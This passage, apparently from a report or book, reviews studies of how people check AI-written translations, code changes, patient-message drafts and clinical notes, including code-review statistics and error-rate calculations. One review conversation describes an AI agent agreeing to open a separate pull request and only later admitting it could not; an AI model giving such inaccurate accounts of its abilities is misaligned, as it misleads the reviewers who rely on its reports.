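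Low pay is not the only cause of missed errors. Van Tellingen and colleagues paid translators at the higher end of standard Dutch rates, but the translators still missed more than a third of the planted errors in ordinary post-editing. Bonuses helped in the maze experiments but not in the emissions experiment. A translation company could test whether the payment method affects how many errors post-editors miss by randomly assigning them to be paid by the word or by the hour and giving them texts with the same planted errors.

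### Applying this to other text

Fluent errors of meaning are probably just as easy to miss in AI-written reports, letters and summaries. The break-even calculation applies to these texts too, but it is harder because few people know how long a report would have taken them without the AI's draft, whereas translators know roughly how many words they can translate in an hour.

A translation is easier to check than a summary, mainly because it should contain everything in the source and nothing else. A post-editor can compare each sentence with its counterpart and look for omissions. A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so its reviewer has to judge whether something important is missing, which may mean reading the whole original. A report that draws on many documents takes even longer to check, because each claim may have a different source. If people miss a third of serious errors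 with the source sentence beside the draft, they may well miss more without it.

The rule to keep as much of the draft as possible is also riskier outside translation. The source text largely determines a translation's content, so a post-editor who follows the rule mostly gives up some choice of wording. An AI-drafted assessment of a benefits claim also determines which facts appear and what conclusion they support. A reviewer who has to keep as much of the draft as possible may hesitate to question either.

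It also matters who reviews the output. Someone reading an AI summary of a meeting they attended already knows what it should say, much like the NLP experts who edited their own abstracts. A colleague who missed the meeting would have to go through the recording to find out.

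## Reviewing code written or suggested by AI

Code is easier to check than a translation in one respect, because a reviewer can run it. But code can work in every case someone tries and still fail in one nobody thought of. Many software teams therefore have a second person read each change before it becomes part of the program, and they now do the same with code from AI systems.

### How code review works

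To change a program, a programmer edits a separate copy and sends the team the proposed change, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls a pull request. Reviewers see a comparison of the old and new code, called a "diff". Suppose an online shop gives a discount on large orders, and the diff replaces "total > 100" with "total >= 100". An order of exactly €100 now gets the discount. The code doesn't show whether it should, so the reviewer has to know the shop's rule or look it up.

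The team's software also runs automated tests, which feed known values into the program and compare the results with the expected ones. Reviewers write comments next to particular lines, the author revises the change, and someone merges it into the main program once a reviewer approves. If the change causes problems later, the team can revert it with another change that undoes it.

Teams review code for reasons besides finding errors. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mentions passing on knowledge and helping newcomers learn the program. If a reviewer approves a change without reading it, the team may end up with code that nobody understands, even if the code contains no mistakes.

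### Editing, asking again or starting over

Programmers who write code themselves know why each line is there. A reviewer has to work that out from the code or ask the author, and when an AI system wrote it, there may be no one who knows. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 55% found large changes hard to review and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

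Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build a small application with their usual AI tools, then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find the right place in their own application.

A developer who finds an error in AI-written code can edit the code, ask the AI system to redo it, or start again by hand. Asking again looks cheapest, but the developer then has to check the new version, which may contain new errors. Suppose writing the request takes one minute, checking the result takes four, and the AI gets it right 60% of the time. If the developer keeps asking until the code is right, the average time is

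$$\frac{1+4}{0.6} \approx 8.3 \text{ minutes}$$

Suppose a developer reviewing AI-written code finds a mistake, and asking the AI to fix it takes one minute, plus the time to check the new version. Editing by hand is faster if it takes less than that total. But a developer who doesn't check the new version spends only the one minute, so having the AI do the repair makes it tempting to skip the second check.

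Some of the developers in Bangladesh made small fixes themselves because explaining them to the AI would have taken as long. They also considered cost, since AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. One developer accepted doubtful code to avoid wasting tokens already paid for, not because of automation bias, and planned to fix any bugs later.

### Suggestions that take one keystroke to accept

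The first widely used AI coding tools suggested a few lines at a time while the programmer typed. Each suggestion appeared in grey, and the programmer accepted it with one key or rejected it by typing something else. Rejecting was therefore about as easy as accepting, which is unusual for AI output.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how long programmers spent checking suggestions from GitHub Copilot. They recorded 21 programmers at work, then had them watch the videos and label what they had been doing at each moment. Programmers often accepted a suggestion before checking it. Some wanted to read it with syntax highlighting, and others accepted several lines one by one before judging them together. Programmers spent about 6 seconds checking each suggestion before the keystroke to accept it, and an average of 15.2 seconds when later checking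 was included. The tools have changed a great deal since 2022, so these times are mainly of historical interest.

Acceptance also depends on habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts, before a suggestion appears on the screen, whether the developer will accept it. The model was built from records of 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. On a test set balanced between accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92.2% of the time. Two of the most useful predictors were the version of the editing software and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted.

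This could mean developers accept or reject suggestions largely out of habit. But those who accept a lot may do routine work that the AI handles well, and the software version partly reflects which AI model the developer was using. The study did not measure whether the accepted code was correct, so these explanations cannot be separated using its data.

Jiang and colleagues propose hiding suggestions that the developer would probably reject, which would save developers from checking many useless ones. The filter would also raise the acceptance rate without improving any of the code, so a company that adopted it could no longer compare its acceptance rates from before and after.

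### How many developers read every line

Latif and colleagues also surveyed 116 people, mostly software engineers in Bangladesh, recruited through professional networks and Facebook groups. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The most common check, used by 73.3%, was to run the code and look at the output. Only 26.7% used unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately.

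All but one respondent had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read the code carefully reported this less often. The link may be weaker than it looks, because people who want to seem conscientious could exaggerate how carefully they read and play down their mistakes. It may also be stronger, because people who skim probably never discover some of the bugs they let through.

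About half of respondents with eight or more years of programming experience read every line, compared with about one in ten of those with up to seven years. Experienced developers may read faster, or may have dealt with the consequences of missed errors more often. They can still be misled. One respondent wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me" after skimming a change and merging it because the AI had listed the special cases it claimed to handle.

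### One company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to review when AI greatly increases the amount of code, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

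The company reached its target. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. They cannot tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, because it affected everyone at the same time.

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were proposing them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

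| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved most of the extra changes with less scrutiny, since reading them as closely as before should have given reviewers more to comment on. However, an approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and the AI review tools may already have pointed out what a person would have mentioned.

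Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer. They received about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The extra 20% is elapsed time, so it may include days when nobody was reading the change.

### What reversions can and cannot show

Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that were reversions fell slightly. It is tempting to conclude that the reviewers had been spending time on checks that weren't needed. But a team reverts a faulty change only if someone notices the fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. So the share of changes that a team reverts is roughly

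$$\text{share with a missed error} \times \text{chance someone notices it} \times \text{chance they revert}$$

Suppose 4% of merged changes contain a serious error, people notice half of these errors, and they revert half of the changes where they notice one. The team reverts 1% of its changes. If the share of changes with serious errors doubles to 8%, but people notice only a quarter of the errors and still revert half of the changes where they notice one, the team still reverts 1%. People could well notice a smaller share of errors when fewer people have read the code.

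The measure has other weaknesses. Teams often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and some faults take months to appear. When output is growing fast, the share of reversions looks smaller because reversions of last month's changes are compared with this month's larger total. He and colleagues also counted reversions without tracing which changes they undid, so readers cannot tell from the figure whether the team reverted AI-written changes more often than others.

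The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same project than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check would miss fixes by colleagues and faults that took longer to appear.

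He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't rule out that reviewers missed more errors than before. Even if they missed the same share of errors, the number missed per developer would have roughly doubled, because there were twice as many changes. Planting known errors in the code would have directly measured how many the thinner review missed.

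### Who reviews AI-written code in public projects

Studies of GitHub conflict on how often people review AI-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-written changes received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that did happen, and people often took part by giving the agent instructions instead of assessing the code themselves.

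Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code; otherwise it gets less. An organisation measuring its own review rate first has to decide whether to count these developers as independent reviewers.

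### More discussion of AI-written code

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, each about a particular block of changed code. Human reviews of AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds than human reviews of human-written code. The latter averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Only 2.3% of the conversations were human reviews of AI-written code.

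More discussion does not necessarily mean more careful checking. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent agreed but later said it could not create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. Those turns added to the repair effort without revealing any new errors.

Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of human reviews of human-written code led to a related change without an AI agent joining the conversation, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. The gap exaggerates any difference in how effective the comments were, because about two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued with a reply from the agent and so could not count towards the 17.5%. Of those that ended before the agent replied, about half led to a change, much the same as for human-written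 code.

### Why developers reject AI review suggestions

AI systems also review code that people have written and can propose replacement lines, which the author decides whether to adopt directly. In Zhong and colleagues' data, authors adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. The AI tools made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so the number adopted was nearly the same, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people.

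Part of the gap comes from poor suggestions. The researchers examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code, and 16.4% were unnecessary. Rejecting these poor suggestions took some care, since someone had to recognize what was wrong with them. In another 24% of cases, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI may well have found a real problem even though its suggestion counts as a failure in the figures.

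Effort may explain much of the rest. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI tool started ended after its first comment, without a reply. The sample contains only suggestions that people answered, so it cannot show whether authors read the unanswered ones and disagreed or never read them. Authors can ignore a tool without consequences, but a colleague whose suggestion they reject may be offended or refuse to approve the change. This would lead authors to adopt more human suggestions even if both kinds were equally good.

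The low adoption rate is therefore weak evidence that developers are careful with AI output. Undercorrection and overcorrection rates would be better evidence, but the study did not measure them.

### Experiments with AI labels and planted faults

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all of the code before modern AI tools existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

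Participants looked at the labelled passages longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. Their eyes moved in similar steps with and without the label, which the researchers take to mean they read equally thoroughly. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them used in their review.

The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found. The experiment therefore shows that the label made people spend more time, but not that they caught more errors. The researchers also told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and people may read more carefully in front of an eye tracker than at the end of a long workday.

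A label can also bias people against AI-written code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, and all passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes. Most participants ignored this information, but there were signs that participants tended to switch to the supposedly human fix. In a real review, such a preference could lead people to overcorrect AI-written code.

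### Making changes easier to check

Before a review starts, teams can reduce the effort it will take, most simply by asking for small changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than other changes and said size mattered more when judging them. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes.

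Splitting a large change lets the reviewer check each part against a single purpose and reject one part while keeping the rest, although the total amount of code to read stays the same. The developer can also ask the AI for one step at a time. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who worked this way added their own expert knowledge to 64% of their requests for code, compared with 47% among those who asked for everything at once. But splitting changes too finely gives reviewers a long queue of trivial approvals, and someone still has to check that the parts work together.

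It also helps if a person writes the tests before the AI writes any code, because the tests then check the code against that person's understanding of the task. An AI that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. In the shop example, it might wrongly assume that an order of exactly €100 gets the discount, write code that gives it, and add a test that expects it, so the test would pass. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes the same objection to tests that an AI produces along with its code, and notes that developers rarely write tests before the code.

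Tests are especially useful for rules that a reader cannot infer from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of an insurance calculation that divides by 365 days when the industry's convention is to use the actual number of days. The code looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the convention. The researchers' tests caught this and similar bugs, but they were certain to, because each had been written in advance to target the exact bug. In real work, tests catch only the errors that their author thought of.

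Whoever submits a change should also state what it is meant to do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. The practitioners were more willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the submitter skipped. The survey asked people what they would do, so it does not show whether this information helps them catch more errors.

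If the statement is the AI's own summary, it may not match what the code does, and it can persuade a reviewer to stop reading, as happened to the developer who trusted the confident tone. The original request gives the reviewer something independent to compare the code with. In the discount example, one sentence from the shop's manager saying that orders of exactly €100 do not qualify would let a reviewer find the error in seconds.

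## Overriding alerts and editing AI drafts in clinical care

When a doctor orders a drug, the software may show an alert, which the doctor can usually dismiss with one click, leaving the order unchanged. When a doctor answers a patient's message or writes up a visit, an AI system may supply a draft for the doctor to edit and sign. Signing the draft unread is as easy as dismissing an alert. The easiest action is therefore to reject the software's output when it is an alert and to accept it when it is a draft.

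### Alerts and the reasons for overriding them

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and a set of rules, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together. If an order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert. A clinician can dismiss a soft alert with a click, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list. A hard stop blocks the order until the clinician takes a further step, usually a phone call to the pharmacy.

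Overriding an alert that is wrong for a particular patient is a correction, and following it is undercorrection. Overriding an alert that is right for the patient is overcorrection.

Clinicians override most alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of how often clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a hospital cannot tell from a high override rate whether its clinicians are careless.

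In one study, reported by the trade publication EHRIntelligence, clinicians overrode all of about 42,000 alerts. The researchers judged only 12.5% of the alerts about doses to be appropriate, and 29.6% of those advising against a drug. Most of the overrides were appropriate (90.5% for the dose alerts and 76.5% for the others). But the clinicians also overrode alerts that mattered. The researchers identified five cases in which a drug harmed a patient, and four of them followed an inappropriate override.

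The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts do not help much either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 88% of the overrides they chose one of three reasons: they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. All three are plans to do something later, and none indicates whether the clinician thought the alert was wrong. The free-text comments were more informative. Some clinicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, and others that the decision belonged to another doctor.

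Many researchers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts stop reading them properly. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of UK hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and more overrides, than those who received fewer than ten. This is weak evidence that the alerts were the cause, since nurses on busy wards probably get more alerts and have less time to read them.

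### A randomised trial of a hard stop

If clinicians dismiss alerts too easily, an obvious remedy is to make alerts harder to dismiss. In a randomised trial published in 2010, a team led by Brian Strom tested this at two Philadelphia hospitals. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the trial went.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic called TMP/Sulfa. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to one of two groups. The control group continued with standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn anyone who had ordered both drugs. When clinicians in the other group ordered both, an alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except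 in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa".

This was a nearly hard stop because clinicians could bypass it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, and 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded. In the control group, clinicians dropped the order on only 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared. This gap may overstate the alert's effect, since a pharmacist's call could easily come after the ten minutes. The alert was most effective in the first three months and became steadily less so, though the two groups still differed at the end.

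The hospitals' ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the control group should go without it. It later ended the trial early because the researchers, in monthly checks, found four patients in the alert group whose treatment had suffered. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin late, by one day and three days. The alert had appeared for only 52 patients. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

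The alert's wording may have contributed. Clinicians with an urgent need for the antibiotic saw an instruction to contact the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic first. A doctor whose patient needed both drugs had to work out alone that the pharmacy could help.

The measure of success has a related flaw, because it includes every abandoned order, whether or not the patient needed the drug. If a doctor gave up on a necessary prescription because the phone line was busy, that would have counted as a success. Strom and Schinnar also say it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. To find out, someone would have to review the records of the patients who received both drugs and count the bleeds.

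### Why hard stops also block sound overrides

A compulsory phone call takes the same effort whether the alert is right or wrong, so it discourages sound overrides along with unsound ones. Suppose that with a soft alert, clinicians override 90% of wrong alerts and 60% of right ones, and that a hard stop lowers these rates to 50% and 15%. Their ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones is the same in both cases (a $d'$ of about 1.03), and only their threshold for overriding has risen. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the alert is right:

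| Overrides per 100 alerts | Soft alert | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| **If 20 alerts are right and 80 wrong** | | |
| Unsound overrides | 12 | 3 |
| Sound overrides | 72 | 40 |
| **If 80 alerts are right and 20 wrong** | | |
| Unsound overrides | 48 | 12 |
| Sound overrides | 18 | 10 |

The hard stop prevents 9 dangerous orders and obstructs 32 good ones when the alert is usually wrong, but prevents 36 and obstructs 8 when the alert is usually right. Strom drew much the same conclusion from the trial. He told HCPLive in *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". His example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

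Hospitals can instead try to make alerts more accurate, for instance by hiding those about minor drug interactions or taking the patient's test results into account. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety research, found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted alerts are associated with fewer medication errors and less harm from drugs. The evidence on harm was weak for medication alerts in general.

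### Physicians who sent faulty replies

In the second kind of task, the clinician edits a draft written by AI. Some online patient portals now offer clinicians an AI-written reply to patients' messages. Medical Economics reported in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* that more than 100 health systems were using generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes.

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in such drafts, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic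 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI drafts. Only one physician addressed all four faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and 15 missed a child's ketoacidosis. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

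Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in, much as the translators in Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment did.

Some errors were also harder to find than others. Anyone reading the reply closely could see a misspelled drug name. To notice the missed ketoacidosis, a physician had to go back to the parent's message and work out what was wrong with the child, which is most of the work of answering it unaided. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance dropped because most drafts were fine. But more than a fifth were faulty, and physicians might check drafts even less carefully if the system erred less often. On the other hand, no real patient was waiting for these replies. The physicians also worked only from drafts,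 so the simulation cannot show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing the reply themselves.

### When drafts beat doctors' own answers

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft, and a third told the AI what to change. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

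| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Answers changed from the draft | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time when changed | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers edited from AI drafts were also more accurate and more complete. Surgeons writing from scratch tended to write very short answers, averaging about 90 characters, and some worried about forgetting something. One told a patient only that complete bed rest was not recommended and that they could resume daily activities, which the raters considered inaccurate and potentially harmful.

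Almost all the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons did not edit. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer, while an unedited draft took roughly 21 seconds (from the averages in the table). That is enough to read 60 words, but leaves little time to think about them. Some surgeons admitted to letting things through. One draft allowed patients to wash their hair after a week, and a surgeon who would have said two weeks left it because it was "not completely wrong". The surgeon had noticed the discrepancy and knew how to fix it, but the difference did not seem worth an edit.

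The AI made new errors when surgeons gave it instructions. When one surgeon asked it to remove the third sentence, it removed the second. The interface highlighted every change, which helped the surgeons notice these errors.

### How much editing a draft needs

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reported that AI drafts could add to clinicians' editing work, citing a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations. The paper itself, by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, supports a narrower claim. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models, and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. They did not time anyone. Instead they compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written, and counted the matching content ($M$), the content a clinician would have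 to add ($A$) and the content to delete ($D$). The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$$

The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25–26% reduction in edits. The reduction is relative to a useless draft of the same length, which the clinician would have to delete in full before writing the reply, so it does not measure how much work a draft saves over writing the reply unaided.

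AI drafts look worse when compared with writing from scratch. The best commercial model's drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of each draft matched. For a ten-sentence reply, such a draft would supply about four of the sentences and 17 unwanted ones, so the clinician would have to delete 17 sentences and write six, instead of writing ten. Deleting is faster than writing, so the draft may still save time, but only if reading and deleting an unwanted sentence takes less than a quarter as long as writing one.

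A good draft can get a low score. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24, because clinicians differ in what they tell patients. The score also assumes that clinicians edit until the text matches what they would have written. But the eye surgeons left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged, so a draft can get much less editing than it needs by this standard. Some of the difference is harmless variation, and some is undercorrection.

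One substantive difference between the drafts and the clinicians' replies was how often they asked about symptoms. Clinicians did so in 36% of their replies, but models without special prompting or training did so in only 2% of theirs. Patient Care Online gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who reported persistent nausea. The draft suggested a change of diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may ask more questions.

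Trials in working clinics have had mixed results on whether AI-drafted replies to patients save time. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found that clinicians in pilots rarely used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened. Researchers at NYU measured a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, but reviewing the drafts may offset this, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

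### Visit notes and what they leave out

An "AI scribe" records and transcribes the conversation between clinician and patient, then drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. Other clinicians will rely on that note later.

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on these tools, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, those notes came from speech recognition software, whose typical mistake is a wrong word that often looks odd in its sentence. Reviewers may catch fewer errors in a language model's fluent summaries. Editing also takes time, and clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft note.

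The two main errors language models make in notes are hallucinations, which add things nobody said, and omissions, which leave out things that matter. O'Kane and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Hallucinations are thus more often serious, but serious omissions can still be more numerous because a transcript is usually much longer than its note. For a visit with 200 sentences of conversation and a 40-sentence note, these rates would give about 0.3 serious hallucinations and 1.2 serious omissions.

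Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements. A clinician who reads that the patient has diabetes may remember that she doesn't. To catch an omission, the clinician has to recall the conversation, decide what belonged in the note, and check whether it is there, with nothing in the text as a reminder. The clinicians who labelled medical terms for Levy and colleagues had a similar difficulty with terms the system had not marked.

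In 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe for two months and used it for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for a study by Taylor, Jost and colleagues, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026). Of these, 18% left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained a hallucination. In 5.3%, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another left out a patient's mention of weight loss and fatigue.

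The true omission rate may be higher because physicians rated drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could not report omitted details they had also forgotten. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error.

Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in the AI drafts and left 14.9% of notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, far too wide a range for differences between patients to explain. Taylor and colleagues did not check whether the signed notes still contained errors, so we can't tell whether the physicians who edited least were missing errors or had no strong views on style.

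### A splint that nobody applied

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tracked errors from draft to finished text. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they produced notes for the same cases by editing AI drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

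The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a note recording that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they had not. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This result is much better than the one in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but it concerns a single error, and all six physicians had written up the same patient by hand shortly before. They therefore knew what had happened, as a doctor who had just treated the patient would, whereas a colleague finishing someone else's paperwork would not. Their earlier work on the cases probably also made the editing faster.

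The audit found six drafts with omissions. Song and colleagues compared these with the handwritten notes and found that 58% of the handwritten notes left out the same item, which suggests that many of the omissions were minor. They did not report whether physicians restored the missing items when editing, so there is no omission figure to compare with the five out of six.

Three other physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, rated the edited notes as more complete, correct, concise and useful than the handwritten ones. They also rated the unedited drafts as slightly more complete and correct than the edited notes, which suggests that editing may have introduced some errors or omissions. This last result is fragile because the raters agreed poorly about correctness and saw each of the same 50 drafts six times. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each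 case, the edited notes were still more useful than the handwritten ones and more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant.

### When editing is safer than writing afresh

Clinicians make mistakes in their own writing too, so a draft does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. Let $e_d$ be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, $m$ the chance that the clinician misses it, $a$ the chance that editing adds a new one, and $e_w$ the chance of a serious error in text the clinician writes unaided. Editing is safer when

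$$e_d \cdot m + a < e_w$$

Suppose 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, and clinicians miss two-thirds of them, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation. About 3.5% of the finished texts would then contain a serious error, even if editing added none. Drafts would be safer only if clinicians made serious errors in more than 3.5% of what they wrote themselves. The two figures come from different tasks, so a health system should measure its own. It should also measure $e_w$, the rate of serious errors in what clinicians write without AI drafts, which is easy to overlook because buyers of a new tool rarely audit the process it replaces.

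Drafts are most likely to help with routine text that busy people write too briefly, such as standard advice after cataract surgery. They also help more when the clinician saw the patient in person and edits the note the same day.

The balance changes when the main task is diagnosis. A clinician who reads a reassuring draft about a stomach bug before thinking about the child's symptoms may never think about them properly. When a message reports new symptoms, the clinician should decide how urgent the problem is and what to ask before seeing a draft. Clinicians should discard a draft that misses the point, as the eye surgeons often did when they strongly disagreed with one, because repairing it sentence by sentence takes longer and keeps more of the AI's reasoning.

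### The lack of evidence on patient harm

Almost none of this research measures what happened to patients. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review of alerts assessed clinical outcomes. Biro and colleagues used invented messages, Song and colleagues used past cases, and the severity ratings at UC Davis are physicians' opinions of the harm an error could have caused. O'Kane and colleagues found that the evidence on the accuracy and risks of AI notes comes mainly from simulations and single-site studies.

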